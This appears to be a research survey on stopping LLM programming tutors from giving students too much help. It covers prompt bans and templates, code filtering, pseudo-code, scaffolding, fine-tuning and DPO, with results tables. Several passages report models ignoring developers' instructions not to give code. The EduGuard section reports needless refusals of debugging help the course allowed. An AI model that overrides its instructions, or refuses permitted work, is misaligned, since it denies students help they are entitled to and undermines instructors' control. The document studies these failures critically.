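In 2023 the developers of `dcc --help` told the model not to fix the program or provide code, but reviewers still found too much code in about half of its explanations. Others had the same problem with models of that period. *CodeHelp* (Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Arto Hellas and colleagues in which 99% of GPT-3.5's replies to students' help requests contained source code. Hellas and colleagues wrote of a "penchant for blurting out model solutions even when you directly ask them not to".

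A ban on one kind of reply doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Explaining a bug leads naturally to the fix, and many explanations in the models' training text end that way. A template can give the reply a different ending. The three-part template that Lee Solano and colleagues used restates the error plainly, gives possible causes, and ends with debugging hints, all in at most five short sentences.

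For the array program whose loop starts at 1, a good reply in this form might be:

> Your program prints an array slot that has no value yet. The loop may not be filling every slot. Try writing down each value of `i` and the slot it fills.

Five short sentences leave little room for a rewritten program. The order may also help, because a model writes its reply from beginning to end and can base the hint on the causes it has just listed.

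The evidence that a template works better than a ban is weak. Lee Solano and colleagues changed the model and the prompt together, so their ratings can't show how much the template helped. The template also keeps a ban on giving the solution in code, so the study doesn't test positive instructions alone. A proper test would give one model the same student errors under three prompts: the ban alone, the template alone, and both together.

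The main prompt in CodeHelp, a tool for a first-year Python course, suggests that telling the models of 2023 what to include was not enough to keep code out of their replies. Liffiton and colleagues told the model to explain the error message and any concepts the student might not understand, then banned code in three different ways. The replies still contained code often enough that the team added a step to remove it.

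### Removing the code afterwards

Liffiton and colleagues could not get one prompt to do everything they wanted reliably, so CodeHelp divides the work.

1. The student fills in a form with the programming language, the relevant code, any error message and a question.
2. The model checks whether anything essential is missing. If so, the student sees a request for it, together with an attempt at an answer.
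3. The model writes two answers. The software keeps the one that better avoids blocks of code and any terms the teacher has ruled out, such as Python's `sum()` when students are meant to add numbers with a loop.
4. If that answer still contains a block of code, a second model rewrites it without the code.

Simply deleting the code in the last step would leave sentences that refer to something the student can't see.

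The filter looks for blocks of code, so it misses a solution inside a sentence. In one of CodeHelp's own examples, a student had written `word.remove(character)`, but Python strings have no `remove` method. The reply explained this and gave the complete fix, `word.replace(character, '')`. Liffiton and colleagues present this as effective help, and it may be, because a beginner is unlikely to guess the name of a method. But if the exercise had been about finding the right method, the filter would still have let the answer through.

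Replies without code can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Another student pasted in an exercise that asked for a `while` loop to print a string's letters from last to first. CodeHelp wrote no code, but it suggested counting down from 11 for "Hello World", whose last letter is at index 10. A program that follows this advice crashes at once, but the student would have to write it to find out.

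Of the 45 students who answered a survey at the end of the course, 80% agreed that CodeHelp had helped them complete their work. 63% agreed that it had helped them learn the material, though the survey did not measure how much they learned. The most common complaint, from 14 students, was that CodeHelp was difficult to use, often because they did not understand their problem well enough to ask about it.

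### Hiding the solution behind pseudo-code

Developers can let the model write a solution and hide it from the student, rather than asking the model to hold it back. *CodeAid* (2024) describes a tool that worked this way in a second-year C course with more than 700 students. When a student asked for help with a bug, the model wrote a corrected program and then listed the changes, and the student saw only the list. The developers found that this produced more accurate advice than asking the model for suggestions alone.

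Halfway through the course, students also began to receive pseudo-code, a line-by-line plan of a program in near-ordinary language. The model wrote real code, a second request turned it into pseudo-code, and the student saw only the pseudo-code. This design does not depend on the model obeying a ban on giving students code.

The researchers checked 1,749 of CodeAid's replies and found that only 2% contained short solutions in actual code. But in a sample of 77 replies from the feature for help with writing code, 53% gave the exact solution to what the student had requested, apparently as pseudo-code. For the array program, "for each `i` from 0 to 9, store `i` in slot `i`" would give away the repair. Because pseudo-code shows the method without the syntax, it can be good help in an exercise about C's syntax but over-help in one about working out the steps. One of the eight teachers interviewed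 for *CodeAid* worried about this in more advanced courses.

Students complained during the course that the replies were often too brief and lacked example code. The developers then made the bug-fixing feature highlight the lines that needed changing. Students praised this in interviews, yet the feature's average rating fell from 2.88 to 2.38 out of 5. The assignments had become more complex by then, so the redesign may not have caused the drop. Only 63% of the sampled bug-fixing replies were correct, and some low ratings were for bad advice rather than withheld code. In an anonymous survey after the course, 57% of 200 respondents said they had used ChatGPT, although the course rules forbade it.

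### Choosing the kind of help first

*EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, chooses the kind of help before the model writes anything. It first classifies the student's question and finds relevant passages in the course materials. The software then chooses one of five responses: explain a concept, give a Socratic hint, locate a bug, correct a misconception, or refuse and offer some guidance instead.

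Llama-3.1-8B writes the reply. A separate model checks whether the course materials support each claim in it, and another check tests for a leaked solution. If more than 20% of the claims lack support, or the reply leaks the solution, Llama writes a second reply. If that also fails, the student gets a refusal with guidance.

Hossain and colleagues tested EduGuard on 600 questions written by instructors and teaching assistants, including some direct demands for the answer. The table shows how often each version gave away an answer when the rules did not allow it.

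| Tutor | Answer leakage |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with a strong Socratic prompt | 22.7% |
| Llama with the same prompt | 25.4% |
| Llama with course materials but no rules on help | 31.2% |
| EduGuard, complete | 9.8% |
| EduGuard without the check of claims | 13.2% |
| EduGuard without the rules on help | 18.8% |
| EduGuard without the choice of response | 27.0% |

The last row is some of the best evidence for telling a model what to produce. Without the choice among five responses, EduGuard still had rules about what not to give away, but it leaked about as often as Llama with only a prompt. However, one of the five responses is a refusal, so part of the benefit may come from refusing more often.

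Course materials alone did not reduce leakage and may have increased it. A lab sheet can contain most of the solution, and in one example the system returned nearly complete code from the lab instructions it had found.

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their leakage scores are partly circular, because the scores depend on instructors' labels for how much help each question allows, and EduGuard works from such rules. To reduce this problem, they also looked for visible signs of leakage, such as complete, runnable code. The models they compared are from 2024, and some newer models leak far less with only a prompt, so these extra steps might add little to them.

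At the default setting, EduGuard's checks also needlessly refused or rewrote 9.7% of acceptable replies. A stricter check of claims raised this to 18.6%, and a looser one lowered it to 5.4% but let through more unsupported claims. Hossain and colleagues examined a sample of errors and found that 15% were overly cautious refusals, which under-help beginners who ask fair questions. For example, EduGuard refused detailed debugging help that the course allowed.

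Ten undergraduates also tried both EduGuard and the GPT-4o mini tutor, on different tasks. Their test scores rose from 68.4% to 81.2% with EduGuard and from 67.9% to 74.2% with GPT-4o mini. EduGuard's advantage was therefore about 6.5 percentage points, roughly half of its 12.8-point gain. With only ten students, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Help that rises and falls

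All these systems decide how much help to give based on a single question. A human tutor would also notice whether the last hint had worked. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tutor called CoMeT that does something similar, described in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*. For each exercise, they listed in advance the decisions the program depends on, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. When a student is stuck on one of them, CoMeT asks about it up to three times, with more help each time, and then makes that one decision for the student.

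The replies in this table are invented, to show how the levels could apply to the array program.

| Level | What the tutor does | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names the decision and points to where the answer is | "Which slot should the loop fill first? Look at the slot you print." |
| 2 | Asks again with a specific hint | "C calls the first slot 0. Is `i` ever 0?" |
| 3 | Works through a smaller problem and asks the student to apply it | "With three slots and a loop from 1 to 2, slot 0 stays empty. What does that tell you about your loop?" |
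| 4 | Makes this decision and moves on | "I'll start `i` at 0, because that is the first slot." |

The level changes by a simple rule:

```
next level = 1                  if the student used the help
             current level + 1  if the student did not use it
             current level      if the tutor gave no help
```

A student who makes progress therefore goes back to the lightest help, even if they needed much more a minute earlier. A student who wants the answer can still wait through three questions, much as students clicked through to the last hint in older tutoring software, but waiting gets them only one decision.

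Hou and colleagues compared CoMeT with an unrestricted tutor and one that only asked questions, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In one sitting, 131 adults did three short Python tasks, each with a different tutor. More than half had less than a year of Python experience or none.

| Per session | Unrestricted | Questions only | CoMeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student asked the tutor to write the program or plan | 51% | 24% | 50% |
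| Lines of code the tutor wrote | 15.4 | 4.5 | 25.3 |
| Complete programs the tutor wrote in the chat | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| Messages from the student | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Effort, out of 5 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Frustration, out of 5 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |

Students found CoMeT less frustrating than the tutor that only asked questions, and they reported about as much effort with both. This is useful because frustration is one of the main reasons students abandon restrictive tutors.

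The paper's headline figure for over-help is misleading. Hou and colleagues report that CoMeT gave the full answer in 6% of sessions, compared with 16% for the questions-only tutor and 60% for the unrestricted one. They counted every session in which the unrestricted tutor wrote a complete program, but for the other two they counted only sessions that triggered an emergency rule, for example because the student was giving up. By the table's plainer measure, CoMeT wrote complete programs as often as the unrestricted tutor, and it wrote more code overall.

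This was partly intentional, because Hou and colleagues wanted students to make the decisions and didn't mind if the tutor then wrote the code. In a course about planning programs, that may not be over-help. But a first-year student who is meant to practise writing loops would lose that practice.

Deciding when to reduce help was difficult because students often did not answer the tutor's questions. Their next message resolved the difficulty 37% of the time after the first question and only 22% after the third. Many pasted in a new plan or program instead of replying. Hou and colleagues found that when CoMeT reduced its help, doing so was no safer after a long explanation than after a brief "it's fine". Reducing help worked worst when the student had written about a different decision, though this finding rested on only 20 cases. They conclude that a tutor should check whether a reply concerns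 the right decision, not how much it says. But they counted a case as a failure only if the tutor later had to make the decision itself, so a student who said "it's fine" but stayed confused could count as a success.

The trial never tested participants without help, and it included only people who completed all three tasks. It also provides little evidence about fading in the usual sense, in which a student needs less support in week eight than in week three.

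### Asking for an attempt first

Another way to limit help is to make students think before they get any. CoMeT locks the code editor until the student has submitted a plan. All three tutors in the trial had this lock, so comparing them can't show whether it helped.

In *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues tried to get the same effect through instructions. Their tool, LeetCoach, runs on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Its system prompt instructs the model to break a problem into input, main logic and output, and to ask how the student would approach each. The model may give small examples of Python syntax unrelated to the problem, but it must never write a complete function. When a student asked for one, LeetCoach declined and suggested starting with how to calculate a total.

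This approach is called cognitive forcing, a term from research on AI-assisted decisions, where people tend to rely less on the computer's advice if they must commit to a choice before seeing it. LeetCoach relies on the model to require an attempt, which it may not do. Tran-Le and colleagues also cite a stricter design from 2025 that hides the AI's code and reveals each line only after the student has worked on the algorithm. This design improved students' performance on similar tasks.

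LeetCoach also has a button that turns a student's pseudo-code into working Python, a step that CodeAid left to students. This makes sense because LeetCoach is for practising algorithms, not syntax, but it would be over-help for someone still learning to write a loop.

In a pilot, 19 students, nine of them novices and the rest more advanced, worked on one problem alone, a second with LeetCoach and a third alone, for about ten minutes each. The novices passed more of the tests on the third problem than on the first. Tran-Le and colleagues call these gains substantial in their abstract, but the gains were not statistically significant. The pilot had no comparison group, and all three problems were on the same topic, so the novices might have improved just as much by practising without LeetCoach.

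### Learning modes that students can switch off

General chat programs now offer tutoring as an option. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) presents a version of ChatGPT that asks guiding questions, gives hints and checks understanding. At its launch in July 2025, study mode was only a set of extra system instructions, which OpenAI had written with teachers and other experts. OpenAI chose this method because it could improve the instructions quickly, and accepted that it would cause "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It planned to train the tutoring behaviour into its main models later.

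Anthropic introduced a similar Socratic mode for universities in April 2025 and later opened it to everyone, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. Northeastern University's *Using Claude Learning Mode to Study* explains that students in the university version start from ready-made instructions they can edit. A student could therefore delete the line that asks Claude to hold back an answer. Google's Gemini has a comparable mode called Guided Learning.

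Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, has a Learning style that asks the user to write some of the code. Anthropic says Claude leaves small pieces of the program for the user and marks them `TODO(human)`. This could suit a large project, where the student still gets to write the interesting part, but in a ten-line exercise, whatever Claude writes may be just what the student was meant to practise. Anthropic's *Output styles* shows that, as of mid-2026, the styles work by adding instructions to the tool's standard ones. Under another style, Proactive, Claude starts building at once and makes routine decisions without asking.

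OpenAI's announcement of study mode includes praise from early student users, but no test of what they learned. None of the trials described here tested these commercial modes. The closest evidence comes from other hint-only tutors, whose students did no better on unaided tests than students without AI.

Students can turn study mode off in the middle of a conversation, and Claude's learning mode at any time. That is reasonable for adults, and it lets someone who has been stuck for an hour get a direct answer, but these modes work only as long as the student wants them to. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off a tutor's restrictions when they could. Even when they can't turn the restrictions off, persistent students can often get answers.

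### Teaching students to ask for hints

Since students can decide how a chat model helps them, teachers can try to influence that decision. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, taught students in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga to write requests with six parts: a role for the AI, the student's level, the problem, the difficulty, what the AI should not reveal, and how it should teach. For the array program, such a request might be:

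> Act as a programming tutor. I'm a beginner in C. This loop should fill ten slots, but slot 0 has no value, and I don't see why. Don't tell me the fix. Give me one hint at a time and wait for my answer.

The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four kinds of instruction, and 431 students completed the study. They scored students' requests on how well the requests covered the six parts. The average score before instruction was about 24%.

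| Instruction | Typical time | Gain at once | Gain after six weeks | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | 1 minute | 8 points | 6 points | 67.2% |
| Reading examples | 3 minutes | 39 points | 15 points | 70.8% |
| Choosing each part from three options | 11 minutes | 45 points | 17 points | 69.1% |
| Writing each part, with automatic feedback | 37 minutes | 51 points | 24 points | 71.0% |

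The group that read a reminder for three minutes had more than half the lasting gain of the group that wrote for 37 minutes, so a busy teacher might reasonably choose the reading. However, the reminder may have had no effect, because students took the first test in week 1 and had their lesson in week 8, and no group went without instruction. The reminder group's small gain could therefore have come from seven weeks of ordinary experience with AI.

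Some of the drop after six weeks may also come from differences between the tests. Students took the first two at home, where they could use a chatbot, and the last on paper during the final exam, with one question instead of three. The gain in telling the AI what not to reveal, which most directly discourages over-help, was among those that faded most.

The tests show that students can write such a request when a researcher asks for one, which is much easier than writing one late at night with a broken program. In every group, students said they had asked AI for this kind of help more than once a week since the lesson. Xiao and colleagues had no logs to check this, and in at least one other programming course, students' reported AI use had almost no relation to their logged use.

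Exam scores did not differ significantly between the four groups, though the trial could have missed a difference of several points. The lesson came about six weeks before the exam, so even students who changed their habits had little time to benefit.

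## Corrections by fine-tuning on example answers

Developers can also change the model itself through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate answers that a good tutor gave or might have given. If none of the examples gives the student a repaired program, the model should learn not to give one either. Researchers have tried this with 60 to 40,000 examples. The replies usually became shorter and more tutor-like, but in some cases they were also wrong more often.

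### What the model is trained to predict

Each training example pairs a prompt, such as a student's program and its error message, with the reply the developers want. For the array program whose loop starts at 1, that reply might be "Which slot does your loop fill first?"

The model works through the reply one token at a time. At each point it has the prompt and the reply so far, and gives every possible next token a probability. The penalty depends on the probability p that it gave to each token of the example reply:

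```
loss = −[ ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + ... + ln p(last token) ]
```

Suppose the model would normally open with "To", as in "To fix this", and gives "Which" a probability of 2%. The penalty for "Which" is −ln 0.02, or 3.9. Training makes "Which" more likely after prompts like this one, and when its probability reaches 30%, the penalty falls to 1.2. The end of the sentence needs less correction, because the model probably already gives "first" a high probability after "Which slot does your loop fill".

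The student's words should not count towards the loss. Yuan, LaCroix and colleagues (2025) found in *CoDAE* that when those words were counted, the model sometimes wrote the student's next message instead of the tutor's. The usual remedy is masking, which excludes every token outside the tutor's reply from the loss. The model still receives the student's message but doesn't learn to produce it. In a long conversation, each of the tutor's turns can become a separate example, with everything before it as the prompt.

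### Low-rank adapters

A model with 8 billion adjustable numbers, or weights, is expensive to retrain in full. Most of the weights sit in large tables, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves these tables as they are and trains a small addition to each:

```
new table = W + (α / r) × B × A
```

W is the original table, which stays frozen. B has as many rows as W but only r columns, and A has only r rows but as many columns as W, so their product has the same shape as W. Developers choose the rank r and the scaling factor α. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B and A together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many.

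A variant called QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each. A model with 32 billion weights then needs about 16 gigabytes to store them instead of 64, which leaves enough memory to train it on a single large graphics processor. The added weights, called adapters, are separate from the original model, so a university can remove them to restore the general-purpose model.

### Why manner is easier to copy than judgement

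A tutor's manner is easier for a model to learn than the tutor's judgement about what to ask, because the manner shows in nearly every example. If 500 replies are short and end in a question, the model is trained on that pattern 500 times. The right question differs from one program to the next. The array example includes a question about the loop, but not the tutor's reason for choosing the loop over the `printf` line. A reply that names the wrong array slot may also differ from the right one by a single token, so the error makes up only a small part of the total penalty.

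Salmon and colleagues ran a small experiment that fits this account. They wrote explanations for 60 broken programs by school students, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on them in under eight minutes, and tested it on 40 other programs. Seven of the original model's 40 replies contained irrelevant material, compared with none of the tuned model's. But the share of useful replies rose only from 70.8% to 71.7%. With 40 test programs, a change of 20 percentage points could have gone undetected, but they found no evidence that the model got better at finding bugs.

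A model also copies the amount of help in its training examples. Each of their examples explained the problem and then stated the fix, so a model that imitated them perfectly would over-help a student who was meant to find the fix.

### GuideLM and its 528 examples

UNSW's `dcc --help` had kept giving students code despite instructions not to. *Towards Pedagogical LLMs with Supervised Fine Tuning for Computing Education* (2024) is an early report on the attempt to fix this. It includes a typical reply from GPT-3.5 to a student whose program used six variables before giving them values. The model advised giving them "some default or initial values". Like the line `numbers[0] = 0;` in the array program, this advice can remove the error without correcting the mistake that caused it.

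Ross, Kansal and colleagues (2025) made the full attempt in *Supervised Fine-Tuning LLMs to Behave as Pedagogical Agents in Programming Education*. They trained a model, GuideLM, on answers written by UNSW's paid teaching assistants. About 13,000 question-and-answer pairs came from the online forum of the university's first programming course. Five senior assistants each reviewed 500 random pairs, keeping a pair only if the answer was correct, self-contained and polite, contained no full code fix and was not over-helpful.

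Only 528 pairs, or 21% of those reviewed, met every criterion. Another 25% were about course administration or otherwise irrelevant, and 53% failed. A pair could fail for reasons unrelated to teaching, such as mentioning an assessment, so most of the assistants' answers were not necessarily bad. But a university can't expect to get a good tutor by fine-tuning a model on unfiltered forum posts.

Ross and colleagues had GPT-4o tidy the grammar of the chosen pairs, then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train two models, GuideLM from GPT-4o and GuideLM-mini from GPT-4o mini. The two models cost US$250 in total, not counting the hours staff spent reviewing.

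They then drew 400 errors from students' C programs, half compile-time and half run-time. All four models, tuned and untuned, explained each error using the old prompt that banned code. Three academics divided the errors among themselves, judged each reply on nine questions and ranked the four replies without knowing which model had written them. The table shows how the share of replies with each property changed after tuning, in percentage points.

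| Property of the reply | GuideLM, compile-time | GuideLM, run-time | GuideLM-mini, compile-time | GuideLM-mini, run-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-helpful | −4.8 | −12.7 | −31.7 | −16.2 |
| Uses few words | +57.2 | +58.4 | +56.6 | +59.2 |
| Gives Socratic guidance | +5.5 | +10.6 | +10.3 | +25.4 |
| Complete | −17.9 | −33.8 | −28.3 | −45.8 |
| Contains an inaccuracy | +19.3 | +25.4 | +28.3 | +30.3 |
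| Suggestions are correct | −11.0 | −21.8 | −20.0 | −31.7 |

The change in length is very large and almost identical in all four columns, as expected if style is the easiest thing to copy. The fall in over-help varies much more between columns. The published percentages suggest that the academics rated replies to about 145 compile-time errors. If so, GuideLM's 4.8-point improvement is a difference of seven replies and could be due to chance.

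Ross and colleagues report "a slight reduction in general accuracy" from tuning, which understates the loss. In three of the four comparisons, tuning reduced correct suggestions by more than it reduced over-help. For GuideLM-mini on run-time errors, the drop in correct suggestions was about twice the drop in over-help. A wrong suggestion can do more damage to a beginner than an over-helpful one, because the student may spend an hour looking in the wrong place and come away with a false idea of how C works.

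### Why experts still ranked GuideLM first

Even so, the academics ranked GuideLM first more often than any other model, for 44.6% of compile-time errors and 32.6% of run-time errors. If they had ranked the four replies at random, each model would have come first 25% of the time.

One explanation is that an expert may reasonably prefer a short hint that leaves the student to find the bug over a complete lecture, even if the hint contains a minor error. In the count of inaccuracies, a loosely used technical term has the same weight as a wrong diagnosis.

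But experts are poorly placed to judge what a beginner loses when a reply is short, because they already know what is wrong with the program and can fill in missing steps that a beginner can't. They also had to read four explanations for every error, which gave them a reason to prefer short ones, and one of the nine questions they answered was about economy of words. Hiding the models' names may not have helped much, because GuideLM's replies were so much shorter that a rater could soon learn to recognise them.

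First places are also a crude measure. A tutor that gave the best reply to 45 errors out of 100 and the worst reply to the other 55 could easily win the most first places, but it would be a poor choice for teaching. GuideLM had more first places and more inaccuracies, which would fit a model that gives excellent replies when it is right but is wrong more often than before. Average ranks and last places would show whether this happened, but Ross and colleagues' discussion relies on first places.

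Like the ratings used in preference training, the rankings also came before anyone could know what a student had learned from the reply.

### Copying a larger model

Good human examples are scarce, so the same UNSW group next had a larger model write them. In this method, called distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the output of a large "teacher" model.

Lee Solano and colleagues had about 230,000 requests for help that students had sent from their compiler. They sampled 40,000 from the first two terms, limiting the number from any one week so that requests made around assignment deadlines would not dominate. GPT-4.1 then explained each error using the three-part template described earlier. The researchers used QLoRA to train three open models on these explanations for one pass through the data.

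The models were tested on errors from later terms. The table shows the share of 100 replies that the teachers rated as passing each criterion, before and after tuning.

| Criterion | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67% → 88% | 74% → 89% | 92% → 92% | 92% |
| Nothing false or irrelevant | 45% → 78% | 61% → 84% | 82% → 85% | 90% |
| Complete | 58% → 71% | 59% → 77% | 78% → 79% | 87% |
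| No Solution | 65% → 85% | 86% → 84% | 81% → 91% | 82% |
| No Overhelp | 73% → 87% | 86% → 92% | 90% → 90% | 95% |

The two small models improved a lot, and the tuned 4-billion-parameter one scored within ten points of GPT-4.1 on every criterion. The 32-billion-parameter model barely changed. Its only sizeable gain was on No Solution, and that gain is about as large as the margin of error for 100 replies. The teachers ranked its tuned replies above its untuned ones only 46% of the time.

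Here tuning made the small models more accurate, the opposite of what happened with GuideLM. The small models probably improved because they learned from 40,000 examples by a teacher that was much better at this task. GuideLM was tuned from GPT-4o, which already explained errors well, and its 528 examples were answers to forum questions rather than explanations of compiler errors. Imitation can therefore improve judgement too, if the examples are better than the model's own answers and numerous enough to cover the kinds of bug that students make. All the errors came from one university's courses, so the gains may be smaller on another university's exercises.

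A student model also learns its teacher's faults, because fine-tuning trains it to reproduce the examples in full. If GPT-4.1 gave away the full solution as often in the training data as in the rated replies (18%), about 7,000 of the 40,000 examples contained one. With tuning, the share of Llama's replies that gave the solution fell from 35% to 15%, while Qwen3-4B's rose from 14% to 16%, leaving both close to their teacher's rate.

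One remedy is to check the examples before training on them. *SocraticRepair*, a tutor for Python debugging, was trained on conversations in which one model played the student and another the tutor. A third model checked each of the tutor's turns and requested a new one if it was wrong or irrelevant. This removes some of the tutor model's mistakes, but the checker may consistently miss some kinds of mistake.

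### Training on whole conversations

Kopytskyi and colleagues trained *SocraticRepair* by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 8,183 tutor turns from these conversations. It disclosed the solution too early in 13% of its test conversations, compared with 33% for GPT-4o, even though its conversations were longer. It is encouraging that a model built to write code can learn to withhold it, since a newer coding model in the same family had scored only 52% overall on Lane and Kageler's tutoring benchmark.

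The tuned model was less good at deciding what to teach. Before each conversation, it was supposed to write a plan of what the student needed to understand and repair. Even when given the correct program, it wrote a technically valid plan in only 11 of 53 cases. Training had included only 419 plans, so more examples might help. The researchers had to give it plans written by GPT-4o before comparing the quality of its replies with GPT-4o's. With those plans, it asked good questions, but its replies were still slightly less accurate than GPT-4o's.

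Cen and Sonkar found something similar when they trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to respect students' own approaches to a problem. The share of conversations in which it supported the student's approach rose from 51% to 61% when the student's reasoning was sound, and from 42% to 60% when it was flawed. The model also learned from the examples to suggest a more efficient method once the student had finished, but it did so much more reliably when the prompt listed the possible solutions, which gave it methods to suggest.

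Yuan and colleagues designed *CoDAE* to reduce what they call over-compliance, giving the answer on request. They took real homework conversations between students and a GPT-4 tutor, mostly about economics, and had a large Qwen model rewrite the tutor's part to guide the student. To some versions of the data they added handwritten replies to students who said "I don't know" or tried to threaten the tutor into answering. They trained four models on four versions of the data and used another model as the judge.

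Yuan and colleagues report in their abstract that the tuned models "effectively resist premature answer disclosure", but only six of the 16 tuned models gave away the answer less often than the original did, and eight gave it away more often. The version with all the extra examples reduced disclosure from 10% to 6% for a Gemma model but raised it from 19% to 51% for Llama-3.1-8B, far too large a change to be luck in a test of 1,000 queries. They don't explain this result. Examples that improve one model can evidently make another worse, so developers have to test each model they tune.

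For *ConvoLearn*, Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam (2026) recruited 500 certified American teachers to tutor a simulated student in Earth science, and 323 finished all their conversations. The website recorded keystrokes to catch teachers who pasted in replies from a chatbot. The researchers then trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the best 1,250 conversations.

Another 31 teachers rated its tutoring at 3.49 out of 5, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.56) and below Gemini 2.0 Flash (3.82). That is a good result for such a small model. But the teachers did not rate Mistral without the training, so their ratings don't measure how much the training contributed. Claude and Gemini also had only a brief instruction naming a teaching style, and might have done better with a fuller prompt.

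Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that imitation teaches "surface form rather than pedagogical purpose", because a model can reproduce a teacher's question without learning when to ask it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* reaches the same conclusion about fine-tuning in general. This is a serious limit for correcting over-help, because a model that has learned to ask questions may keep asking them when the student needs to be told something directly.

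### Where the accuracy goes

The same review warns that training on tutoring dialogues makes models less truthful and worse at reasoning, but the experiment behind this warning had a narrower result. In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024) trained Vicuna, an early open chat model, on biology tutoring conversations. They trained one version to write the student's lines, including the mistakes, and another to write the tutor's.

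| Vicuna 7B | School science questions | Questions that invite common falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53% | 33% |
| Trained on the tutor's lines | 52% | 35% |
| Trained on the student's lines | 41% | 24% |

The damage came almost entirely from training the model to imitate students. Training on the tutor's lines left these scores about the same, although the model trained on them did somewhat worse when it had to write its own answers to the second set of questions. This is another reason to mask the student's words during training.

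GuideLM was trained only on tutors' answers, so its loss of accuracy needs another explanation. Ross and colleagues attribute it to a known side effect of fine-tuning on new data. The brevity of the examples may also have contributed. A model that writes a long explanation can work out the bug before it makes a suggestion, but one trained to reply in two sentences has to make its suggestion almost immediately. The three-part template lets the model do some of this work first by putting the causes before the hints, and CodeAid let it do more by having it start with a hidden corrected program.

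Nobody has tested this explanation for GuideLM. A developer could test it by adding a hidden diagnosis to each of the 528 examples and training the model to write the diagnosis before the hint. If accuracy recovered, students could get short replies without the extra mistakes.

### No results from learners yet

None of these fine-tuning studies tested whether students learned more from a tuned model. Some had teachers or academics judge the replies, and others used simulated students and LLM judges. Ross and colleagues put both GuideLM models into an A/B test, in which different students get different models, but reported no results from it. Five months later, Lee Solano and colleagues still listed classroom studies as future work.

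The case for tuning a large model has weakened. Developers have to repeat the tuning whenever a better base model appears, and Ross and colleagues themselves would prefer to get the same behaviour without changing the weights. In the later UNSW ratings, untuned GPT-4.1 with the three-part template passed No Overhelp more often than any of the tuned models. Tuning makes more sense for a university that wants to run a small model on its own computers so that students' programs never leave the campus.

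## Corrections by preference training and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model only on replies to imitate. These can include a good question about a beginner's faulty loop, but nothing in the training marks the corrected code as a worse reply. Preference training includes both replies and labels the corrected code as the one to avoid. In reinforcement learning, the model tutors someone and receives a reward based on how the conversation went. Developers already use preference training and reinforcement learning to make chat models helpful in general, so a tutor's developer mostly has to change what counts as a good reply.

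### One training pair

Most of this work uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chat model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. Take the array program whose loop starts at 1 and leaves slot 0 empty. The prompt is the student's program and error message. The preferred reply might be "Which slot does your loop fill first?", and the rejected one "Add `numbers[0] = 0;` before the `printf` line." The loss for this pair is:

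```
loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − ln( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) ] )
```

Here x is the prompt, w is the preferred reply and l is the rejected one. As in the formula for training against a reward model, π is the model being trained, π₀ is the model before this stage (usually already fine-tuned on good examples), and a larger β keeps π closer to π₀. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability.

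At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training then makes the question four times as likely as before and the patch a quarter as likely. The bracket becomes ln 16, or 2.77. With β at 0.5, the loss drops to 0.22 and can't fall much further. With β at 0.1, it drops only to 0.56, so training keeps raising the question's probability relative to the patch's.

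The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' likelihoods, so it can fall even when both replies become less likely, as long as the patch's likelihood drops more. DPO can therefore train a model to avoid the patch without making it more likely to ask the question, and the model may write something else instead.

### Learning from a larger model's choices

Sonkar and colleagues introduced the term pedagogical alignment and proposed preference training to achieve it. They used 1,738 conversations about biology in which GPT-4 wrote both the student's part and the tutor's. Before each reply, the tutor had to label the student's last answer (such as correct or partly correct), its own next action (such as giving a hint or the solution), and the state of the current subproblem.

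The researchers fine-tuned three open models on 600 of these conversations. They then compared each model with GPT-4 on another 600. Wherever any label differed, they used GPT-4's reply as the preferred one and the smaller model's reply as the rejected one.

| Model | Labels matching GPT-4's after fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 74% |
| Zephyr 7B | 23% | 73% |

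Sonkar and colleagues call this measure pedagogical alignment accuracy, but it measures agreement with GPT-4, so a model that copied a bad GPT-4 decision would be scored as correct. The preference-trained models also learned from a second set of 600 conversations, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. Zephyr's 50-point jump probably reflects how badly its fine-tuning went more than the benefit of preference training.

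The gains from preference training lasted through longer conversations. By the eighth round, the fine-tuned Llama's agreement had fallen from 75% to 60%, while the preference-trained versions stayed at about 75%. This could matter in practice because tutoring models tend to get worse as a conversation goes on.

Another test directly measured whether the models favored hints. It used perplexity, which is lower for text that a model is more likely to write.

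| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity of a hint | Perplexity of a premature solution |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.02 | 2.04 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.77 | 2.44 |
| After DPO | 1.70 | 2.45 |

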